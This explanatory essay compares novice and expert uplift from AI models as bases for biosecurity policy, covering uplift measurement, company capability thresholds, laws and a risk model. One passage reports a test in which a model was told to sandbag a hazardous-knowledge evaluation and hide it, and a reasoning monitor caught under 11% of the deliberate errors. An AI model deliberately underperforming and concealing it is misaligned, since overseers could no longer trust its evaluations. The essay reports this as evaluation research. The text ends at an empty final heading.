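# Expert uplift and novice uplift as bases for AI biosecurity policy

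## What uplift, novice and expert mean, and the question for policy

Biosecurity is the effort to keep people from misusing pathogens and toxins. Since about 2023 it has had to take account of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can explain a scientific paper, help plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Most people who ask for such help are students, doctors and researchers, but a few might intend harm, and their expertise varies widely. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that models might help people with minimal expertise recreate a biological threat and help highly skilled people create weapons.

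A safeguard built for one end of that range may do nothing at the other. Suppose a company trains a filter to block beginners' questions about well-known dangerous pathogens. A trained microbiologist has no need to ask them. The microbiologist might want help that looks much like what a vaccine researcher wants, so a filter broad enough to block the microbiologist will also hinder the researcher. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company relies on filters, with exemptions for trusted users, to guard against misuse by people with basic training. For models that could substitute for scarce expertise, it plans to extend those protections to a wider set of uses. It also recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard, with protections that even well-funded and well-staffed teams would be unlikely to defeat reliably. How much these safeguards should burden legitimate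 science depends on whether novices or experts pose the greater danger, and on what obstacles experts already face.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI model than with other available tools, such as the internet. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, described an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained information relevant to causing a pandemic. No second group of students looked for the same information with a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. Sandbrink called for studies that measure how much AI helps compared with the internet.

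Researchers have since run such studies. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 people to do laboratory tasks with AI models and the internet, and 76 to do them with the internet alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made a similar comparison for questions and coding problems that people can work through at a computer. The internet-only condition is now slightly artificial, because both teams had to take steps to keep AI out of it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, and Zhang and colleagues had participants avoid the AI summaries at the top of Google's results.

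Companies have chosen other baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help to novices against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a baseline in which the best AI models available are those of 2023.

The choice of baseline matters because if a company compared each new model only with the one before it, every release might add a little uplift and none would look dangerous, even if the total had become large. A baseline fixed in the past avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether holding back one model would make any difference once people can get similar help elsewhere.

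### Ratios and differences

Even with an agreed baseline, the same result can look large or small depending on how it is expressed. Across the tests that Zhang and colleagues set, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it. That is more than triple (17 ÷ 5 = 3.4), or a gain of about 12 percentage points, and novices with AI still got about 83% of answers wrong. The paper's headline figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer with AI, roughly one right for every five wrong, with the odds without it, about one for every 19. (The rounded percentages give 3.9; the published figure comes from the paper's statistical model.) When success becomes more likely, an odds ratio always exceeds the plain ratio, so a reader who mistakes it for the plain ratio will overstate the gain.

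The choice between measuring uplift as a ratio or as a difference can change which group appears to gain more. In an invented example, a hundred novices and a hundred experts each attempt the same difficult project. Help from a model raises the novices' success rate from 5% to 17% and the experts' from 60% to 80%. The novices gain more by ratio (3.4 times against 1.3), but the experts gain more by difference (20 additional successes against 12).

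Both calculations are correct. The ratio measures how much the model changed what one group could do, and a small gain produces a large ratio when the starting rate is close to zero. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 is fivefold. The ratio is also capped for people who already succeed often, since someone who succeeds 60% of the time cannot triple that rate. The difference in success rates, multiplied by the number of attempts, gives the number of extra successes, which is closer to what a government worried about attacks would want to know. Neither figure accounts for an expert who uses the model to attempt something harder than before.

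### Novices, experts and the people between them

A novice is a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. An expert has doctoral-level training and practical experience in a relevant branch of biology. Partly trained people, such as biology graduates or scientists from another branch, fall between the two. These boundaries are rough, and the sources draw them in different places.

Hong and colleagues accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the laboratory techniques used in their trial. Most still had some scientific or technical background. Undergraduates made up 81% of the group, half came from biological fields, and about a third came from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. Zhang and colleagues defined novices more loosely, as people with little or no experience of conducting complex biological experiments, and recruited two different groups.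 Ten people, including graduates in English, film, sociology and creative writing, answered the written questions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks.

The companies have a different kind of person in mind. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines a "novice" as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". That wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was redrafting the framework. Anthropic refers to people with basic technical backgrounds and gives an undergraduate STEM degree as its example.

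So a film graduate who counted as a novice for Zhang and colleagues has too little training to fit either company's description. A biology graduate with two years of laboratory courses fits both descriptions, but is partly trained by the definition above and could not have joined Hong and colleagues' trial. A trial that finds little uplift among novices in the laboratory sense therefore does not settle whether a model has crossed a company's threshold for novices.

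The difference between novices and experts may matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users get more out of a model because they can ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and fit good ones into work they already understand, whereas beginners may not know what to ask next. This is a hypothesis to explain their results, and their data do not directly support it. On the one task with enough successes to check, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped. But everyone had so little experience that the trial could hardly have shown such an effect.

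The term "expert" also needs a careful definition. Training and practical experience are a better basis for it than test scores, because a chatbot can raise a person's score more easily than it can supply either. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their tests, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three of them. The comparison was not quite even, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on a question from the virology test. Still, a definition by test score would count anyone with a good chatbot as an expert, including people who had never worked in a laboratory.

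Anthropic further distinguishes world-leading specialists from other experts in its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold considers a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and the support of people who recently earned doctorates from leading programmes. It depends on whether a model could give this team help that it could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The people receiving that help are already experts by any ordinary standard.

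### The floor and the ceiling

Uplift can differ in what it makes possible as well as in who receives it. A model can help more people do what some could already do, or help the most capable people do something new.

Sandbrink applied this distinction to AI in 2023, writing of lower "barriers" rather than a lower floor, and linked each effect to a type of system. Language models combine existing knowledge and adapt it to the user, so they would mainly give more people access to existing capabilities. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly extend what sophisticated users could achieve. Without either type of system, only a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm. Sandbrink was most worried about the combination of both, which would let more people reach a higher limit of capability, but described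 the risks as still largely speculative.

The match between effects and systems was never exact. Sandbrink expected that design tools might one day lower barriers too, if their designs came to work without laboratory testing. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that language models which carry out long tasks on their own now blur the division, because they can operate design tools for novices and experts alike. (They write of "raising" the floor, and mean the same thing: the least that people can do goes up as the skill they need comes down.)

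Company thresholds largely pair novices with the floor and experts with the ceiling. But a model can also help experts do something familiar faster or more reliably, which does not raise the ceiling. A policy that considers expert uplift only when the ceiling rises will miss this. *Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, lists two ways in which OpenAI thought people might misuse its ChatGPT Agent. One was "novice uplift". The other was "expert enhancement", in which experts could more easily produce or use threats that are already known.

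### Tacit knowledge and research that cuts both ways

Much of what separates an expert from a novice is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to teach in writing. Sandbrink distinguishes several kinds and expects AI to affect them unequally. Some is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of a practised laboratory worker, and a text-based assistant can do little to supply it. Some consists of small adjustments that people haven't written down but could describe if asked. Some is spread across a group whose members each know a different field. A model trained on a large amount of scientific writing might supply part of the last two kinds.

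How much tacit knowledge protects against misuse is disputed, and assumptions about which tasks require it can be wrong. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to find one of their tasks difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI completed it.

Experts also do work that novices do not, and some of it, generally called dual-use research, is dangerous in itself. The charter of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, defines this as biological research with a legitimate purpose that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security (cited in Shea, 2007, *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a report for the US Congress). Read broadly, this covers much of microbiology. The narrower term, dual-use research of concern, covers legitimate life-science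 research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

People already disagreed about where to draw the line when Shea wrote. Some institutions went by the organism, often using the list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession and transfer US law restricts. Others wanted to go by what an experiment might lead to, regardless of the organism. A list is easy to apply but will miss a worrying experiment on an unlisted organism. Criteria based on what an experiment might lead to can catch it, but applying them takes judgement, and people's judgements differ. An AI company faces much the same choice when it decides which research questions its model should answer.

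Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Taken literally, the phrase covers a lot of harmless work, such as altering bacteria so that they produce insulin. The policy dispute is about the small part of this research that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Defenders of that work hope to learn which naturally occurring changes health agencies should watch for. Critics fear an accident, or that someone will use the findings to make such changes deliberately.

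### Two questions for policy

The policy question is how to weight uplift for novices against uplift for experts. Novices far outnumber experts, but most novices would fail at anything ambitious even with help. Experts start much closer to success, and some might attempt something worse than any known threat. Answering the question requires at least a rough estimate of how many people in each group would try, how much a model changes their chances, and how much harm would follow.

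The other question is what has constrained experts. Withholding basic information does little to stop people who already have it, so any restraint on them has to come from somewhere else. In the early 2000s, a US National Academies committee led by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a system for reviewing worrying biology experiments. Governments, funders, journals and laboratories have since tried several ways of overseeing skilled scientists. Shea found in 2007 that the parties to the debate had generally reached no consensus on the best approach.

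## How AI companies and laws now set thresholds for novices and experts

OpenAI and Anthropic each address the weighting question with two capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. In each pair, one threshold concerns people with modest training and known weapons, and the other concerns skilled people and new weapons. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical, and Anthropic's are CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". The table gives the key wording from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company was still applying in September 2026, and from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026.

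| Threshold | Assumed user | Help that would cross it | Baseline | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating "known biological or chemical threats" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Tightens security, and adds safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Enough to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a full engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention" | None stated | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
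| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate STEM degree | Ability to "significantly help" them obtain and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None stated | Keeps its filters, vetted exemptions and security controls at least as strong as they are |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to novel weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | Extends those protections to more uses, and advises policymakers on detection and response |

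OpenAI expects a model at High to make attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. A model at Critical could spread the ability to create something that kills millions of people. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's CB-2 counts only weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

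Novices matter in Anthropic's policy mainly because there are so many of them. When the company narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft of the model. At CB-2, a single theft by a capable team might be enough to create the danger, which is perhaps why Anthropic recommends much stronger protection against theft there.

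The two companies also describe different experts. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "an expert" and doesn't mention money or colleagues, while Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a funded team that lacks a specialist. A model might therefore cross one threshold and not the other. One that let a lone virologist develop a dangerous new agent would be Critical for OpenAI, even if it couldn't replace a world-leading specialist. OpenAI's alternative test, a full cycle without human intervention, doesn't depend on the user's expertise. It also covers agents that are already known and regulated, so it isn't purely a test of the ceiling.

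The thresholds are vague about how much help counts and for how many people. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objected that it isn't clear whether OpenAI's High threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a basic technical background, 0.01% would be a hundred people. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is vague in the same way.

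On paper, OpenAI's policy is stricter than Anthropic's once a model crosses the expert threshold. OpenAI would have to stop development until it had worked out adequate safeguards, while Anthropic would widen its existing ones. There is a precedent for OpenAI's rule in cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI paused workloads that did not comply with its new internal safeguards, brought them into compliance, and released the model in September. So reaching Critical need not mean a long halt if the company judges that its safeguards are ready.

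Google DeepMind classifies users by their resources rather than their skill. In version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the threshold for misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors". That category includes a postdoctoral researcher with no money but may exclude a wealthy group with no biologists. A model reaches the threshold if it gives these actors enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". The definition does not specify a baseline year or a level of training, and there is no separate threshold for experts. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the company must make a case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

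### How Anthropic's expert threshold changed

Anthropic has rewritten its expert threshold twice since adding it on 31 March 2025, the date given in the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The original applied to models that could substantially raise the weapons-development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs". That description would have excluded a terrorist group with a few trained biologists, however much a model helped it.

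Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the threshold's restriction to states and extended it to models able to "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. It also changed the purpose of thresholds. Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. In version 3.0, the company separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

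Version 3.3, released on 26 May 2026, introduced the current wording, "functionally substitute", and changed the kind of help that counts. If a model cut a competent team of biologists' project from two years to one, the February wording would plausibly have covered it, since halving the time is significant help. Under the May wording, that saving is not enough by itself, because the model must take the place of a world-leading specialist.

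Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revision among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models released in September states the underlying claim, that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, a model could make an expert team much faster at routine work without helping it with the step it could not do before. Models that added little to the danger would then cross a threshold based on general helpfulness.

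The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that it was reasonable to treat models removing scarce expertise as a barrier as the main scenario, but worried about looking only at that route. A team might lack one specific thing, and a model that supplied it could make a large difference without replacing anyone. Anthropic's new threshold is about right if such teams lack a rare kind of judgement needed throughout a project, but too narrow if they tend to get stuck on a few particular problems, because it will then miss help that matters.

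Mowshowitz also objected to changing the rules when a model is close to triggering them. Thresholds were supposed to be advance commitments that a company would take a certain step if a model could do a certain thing. He now expects that when a model technically crosses a line in a way that looks harmless, the company will move the line. He would let a company relax a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially with a release pending.

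The timing of the change gives the objection some force. Anthropic has acknowledged that Mythos 5, its most capable released model at the time of the August report, could help well-resourced expert teams. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's models may now give significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. In its explanation, Anthropic defends the new wording on its merits but doesn't say why it couldn't have delayed the change, or declared the old threshold crossed and then argued for a better one.

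The revision may have mattered less in practice than one would expect from the argument over it. Mowshowitz himself described the biology filters on Anthropic's public models as draconian, and he expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. The larger failure was that the filters did not run on a stream of contractor conversations for almost a year, which no choice of threshold would have prevented.

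The August report also shows how Anthropic estimates this risk. By Mowshowitz's account, the company gave each capable actor a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and any such weapon a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives a 1 in 500 chance for one actor (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20). The overall range he reports is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits the individual figures if there are about ten such actors.

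Mowshowitz thought these numbers too low, particularly the chance of accidental release. He also pointed out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, and that a state would be more likely to try if it believed it could succeed. Holding the first two figures fixed as models improve would therefore underestimate expert uplift. Even so, Anthropic's own upper figure is a 2% chance per decade of an event worse than the pandemic, which is a large risk from only about ten actors.

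### Where current models stand

The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are now above the novice threshold and, according to the companies' latest detailed assessments, below the expert one. The two companies differ in how confident they are that their models have crossed the novice threshold.

As a precaution, OpenAI classifies its models as High. It did so with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, although the *ChatGPT agent* system card acknowledged that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra reached OpenAI's provisional pass marks on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. Astra passed one of the three only because OpenAI counted the model's refusals as correct answers, a cautious rule that gives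 an upper bound on ability. OpenAI added that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

In its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2.

The evidence that models remain below the expert thresholds is more limited than the evidence on the novice ones. For Critical, OpenAI relied on four tests in which a model predicts the results of biological experiments. Astra came closest on a test involving a type of viral vector used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. On a test of how mutations affect a human protein, it scored 0.40 against 0.60. OpenAI set the marks for its three newest tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledged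 that setting them was difficult. The tests measure parts of design ability. None requires a model to complete an engineering cycle, which is the other way to reach Critical, or measures the creative thinking that OpenAI also lists as a bottleneck.

Low scores are weak evidence of low ability, because better prompting or longer runs might raise them. A newer worry is that a model could score badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so the test isn't evidence that it faked its biology results, but it does mean that OpenAI would struggle to detect a model that did.

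Anthropic's finding on CB-2 depends more on human judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, noted that the company relies on evaluations that take a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers could find dated from May 2026, more than three months before the model's release. Expert judgement is probably a better guide than a quiz to whether a model can replace a specialist, but it is slower to repeat and harder for outsiders to check.

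Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. OpenAI rates both models in that release, Astra and Sol, as High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that Astra showed mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with strong biology safeguards on the public version and the other version reserved for organisations that apply for access.

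When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model had not reached its threshold for these weapons. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so an assessment from a year earlier is a poor guide to the newer model.

### What the laws count

GovAI says company frameworks were a foundation for California's and New York's AI laws and the European Union's AI Act. But the laws don't use the frameworks' division between novices and experts, and they describe the danger in quite different terms.

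The earliest of these legal definitions was about novices. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. One of the dangers that brought a model within the order's definition was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that helped only trained virologists would not have met this part of the definition, but the listed dangers were only examples, and the government could have relied on a broader clause. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

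California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the word "expert" to the help a model gives rather than to the person who receives it. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition covers such help whether the recipient is a novice or a specialist.

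California's figure of 50 people is far below OpenAI's figure of thousands or Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19, so a risk can be catastrophic under state law but fall below a company's own threshold. Anthropic therefore handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion covers much of what a novice might look up, but it would not obviously cover help in applying public information to a particular problem, which is where a model may be most useful to either novices or experts.

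The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm to 100 or more people from the creation or use of such a weapon, and did not mention anyone's expertise. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's definition may spread further, since Anthropic (2026) recommended in a June policy proposal that new legislation on advanced AI adopt a definition in line with it.

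The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering both novices and experts. Its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which corresponds to novice uplift, and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", which corresponds to expert uplift. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce against them since August 2026. Neither the code nor SB 53 sets a maximum level of biological ability for models. Developers have to define and explain their own risk levels, so how much weight to give experts is still largely their decision.

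## A way to compare the risk from novices with the risk from experts

To compare novices with experts, it helps to write the risk that AI adds for each group as a product of five terms:

*added risk = number of people × share with intent × increase in chance of success × harm if successful × share not stopped by existing controls*

The first term counts everyone with a given level of training. Multiplying it by the share with intent leaves those who would make a serious attempt to cause mass harm in a given period. The increase in chance of success is uplift expressed as a difference, not as a ratio. Harm is the average number of deaths from a successful attack. The last term allows for safeguards outside the AI model, such as material licensing and order screening, which stop some attempts whatever the model does. (The chance of success therefore has to describe what people could do if nobody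 interfered, or the safeguards would count twice.)

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a shorter version that multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm. Splitting the number of attacks into the number of people and their intent allows comparison between groups. Several of these values are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so the numbers that follow are illustrative, but they can still show which assumptions determine the answer.

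### The head-count and what it takes to outweigh it

Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they had the means. The United States has roughly 300 million people, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a doctorate in biology. That makes 300 people with intent in the general population and an average of 0.2 among the biologists, or about one in a country five times the size. For the two groups to add equal risk, the product of the other three terms must be 1,500 times larger for an expert than for a novice (300 ÷ 0.2).

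An expert's gain from a model can be more than 1,500 times an untrained person's, because the untrained person's chance of success may hardly change. If a model raises that chance from zero to 1 in 10,000 and raises an expert's by 20 percentage points, the expert's gain is 2,000 times larger, before counting any difference in the harm each could cause.

The calculation also counts the whole population as novices, whereas company thresholds are defined for people with a basic technical education. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 435,000 Americans a year earn a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and counts about 25 years of these graduates as relevant, or roughly 11 million people. The table starts from the original example and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

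| Assumption changed | Novices with intent | Experts with intent | How many times larger the experts' remaining terms must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0.2 | 1,500 |
| Novices have a technical degree | 11 | 0.2 | 55 |
| Experts are ten times as likely to try | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| An expert's weapon does four times the harm | 11 | 2 | 1.4 |

The tenfold difference in intent is Righetti's assumption. The fourfold difference in harm comes from two of Righetti's averages, 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic caused by a known virus and 10 million if AI had also helped to find a more dangerous one. After both changes, experts add more risk if their chance of success rises only one and a half times as much as a novice's. If a novel agent did 40 times the harm instead of four, experts would add more risk even if a novice's chance of success rose seven times as much as theirs.

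### Why the number of steps matters

The comparison therefore depends largely on how much a model raises each group's chance of success. An attack succeeds only if every step works, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that even a great deal of help with information may barely raise this product while the physical steps remain hard.

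Suppose a hypothetical project requires both the right knowledge and the practical skill to apply it. A model raises a novice's chance of getting the knowledge right from 10% to 90%, but the novice's chance of carrying out the work stays at 1%, so the overall chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. The same model raises an expert's chance of getting the knowledge right from 70% to 90%. The expert's chance of carrying out the work stays at 60%, so the overall chance rises from 42% to 54%. The novice becomes nine times as likely to succeed but gains only 0.8 percentage points, while the expert gains 12.

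In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a general model of this kind, in which weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. They found that the most likely perpetrator of a biological attack or release would be a powerful actor, but that weaker actors quickly become more likely perpetrators as the number of necessary steps falls.

For example, if a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step and an expert has 90%, the novice's chance of completing ten steps is about 1 in 1,000. The expert's is 35%, roughly 360 times higher. Over five steps, the chances are 3% and 59%, so the expert is only 19 times more likely to succeed. If there are 55 novices with intent for every such expert, as in the second row of the table, experts as a group are the greater danger at ten steps, but novices are at five.

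Sandberg and Nelson caution, as Montague (2023) notes, that their conclusion about which actors matter most may fail if one step is much harder than the others. Removing routine steps then changes little, because success depends mainly on getting past the hard one. A model that took over most of the routine work might therefore help novices less than the calculation suggests, and a model that assisted only with the hard step could be a big help to people who were already close to managing it.

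### A fuller estimate

Righetti has published the most detailed estimate of the terms for separate groups. It covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people who release a known virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make such a virus in a laboratory and helps with planning. The comparison assumes companies have put no safeguards on the model.

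| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus, without AI and with it | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try each year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
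| Annual chance of an attack | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |
| Share of the risk that AI adds | 12% | 68% | 20% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the central values above them, so they differ somewhat from Righetti's published totals, which come from simulations. The third row corresponds to the last term in the formula. Righetti thinks PhDs would get past practical obstacles more often, partly because they can give a reason for their work that seems legitimate.

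On these figures, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI but only an eighth of the risk that AI adds. STEM graduates account for about two-thirds of the added risk. This seems to favour a policy aimed at people with modest training.

However, the result depends heavily on how Righetti defines the scenario. A rise from 1% to 11% multiplies graduates' odds of success by about 12, while a rise from 20% to 40% multiplies PhDs' odds by less than three. If a model instead tripled everyone's odds, graduates would go from 1% to about 3%, and PhDs from 20% to 43%. If intent stayed the same, PhDs would add more than twice as much risk as STEM graduates. If graduates' intent doubled, as Righetti assumes, graduates would again add slightly more risk than PhDs. So the ranking depends on whether AI narrows the gap in skill or multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor,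 which trials could measure.

Righetti also assumes the same average death toll for every group's attacks, and suggests that future work might vary it. In a further scenario, AI helps all three groups find more dangerous viruses, which makes an epidemic 1.5 times as likely and four times as deadly. If only the PhDs could use this help, they would add about twice as much risk as the STEM graduates.

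The estimates are very uncertain even with the structure unchanged. Righetti's central estimate is that AI would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, but the 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the analysis and gave similar central estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They were responding to Righetti's work, so their agreement is not fully independent support.

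### Novices, experts or the people between them

People who would put novices first usually start with the large number of novices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds an argument about motive in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes the kind of person who could release a plague today as probably a PhD with a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill at random, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. A sufficiently capable model would break that correlation by giving the ability to people who have the motive but lack the skill.

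Righetti instead assumes that experts are more likely to try, because biologists are more aware that such weapons are possible and people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. The biosecurity experts and forecasters whom Righetti surveyed also thought PhDs far more likely to try than other people, although Righetti found some of their answers unreasonably high. If experts were a tenth as likely to try as technical graduates, rather than ten times as likely, the factor of 5.5 in the first table would become 550.

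Many terrorists have been fairly well educated, but that doesn't settle the question. Amodei points out that if an attack requires great skill, those who succeed will be skilled even if most people with the motive are not. This point about selection is fair, but it also means the historical record can't confirm Amodei's view until the skill requirement falls.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not choose this kind of attack even if they could carry it out. It might take months, and many of them may lack the patience. Righetti used past plots, a survey and other evidence to estimate that, of people who put in at least one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. By that estimate, a model that helped novices succeed in three months would help four times as many of them as one that took a year. Amodei replies that ideological terrorists can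 be very patient, and that even if the motive is rare, it only has to occur once.

The argument for putting experts first rests partly on how much harm they could cause. In most of the estimates that Righetti compares, the average death toll of an epidemic is between 1 million and 4.5 million. Without events that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A small chance of an extreme event therefore accounts for much of the expected harm. If only experts could cause such an event, they could account for more expected harm than a much larger number of novices who could at most reproduce a known threat.

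The other part of the argument is that trained people should get useful help from a model before beginners do, because they can make better use of its answers. By the time a beginner can complete a difficult project with AI, trained people may have been using similar models for years to get past particular obstacles. Expert uplift would therefore give an earlier warning than novice success. A company that waited for novices to succeed in a trial could keep releasing more capable models in the meantime.

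Others worry most about partly trained people. A biology graduate may know the basics of laboratory work but lack one piece of knowledge or get stuck at one stage, and an AI model may be able to supply what is missing. There are also many more such people than experts. Sandberg and Nelson's model gives this view some support, because it assumes that the chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve as an actor's power increases, so the same increase in power has the largest effect in the middle of the curve. If an AI model triples a person's odds, a 1% chance of success becomes 3%, a 30% chance becomes 56%, and a 90% chance becomes 96%.

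Who is in the middle depends on the task. Righetti gives biology PhDs only a 20% chance of making a known virus, so on that estimate many specialists could still gain a lot. The large share of added risk from STEM graduates doesn't show who is in the middle either, because that category combines biology graduates with engineers and mathematicians who may never have worked in a laboratory. Separate estimates for these groups would be more useful for policy, since a threshold defined by a "basic technical background" also combines them.

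### Whether experts must benefit first

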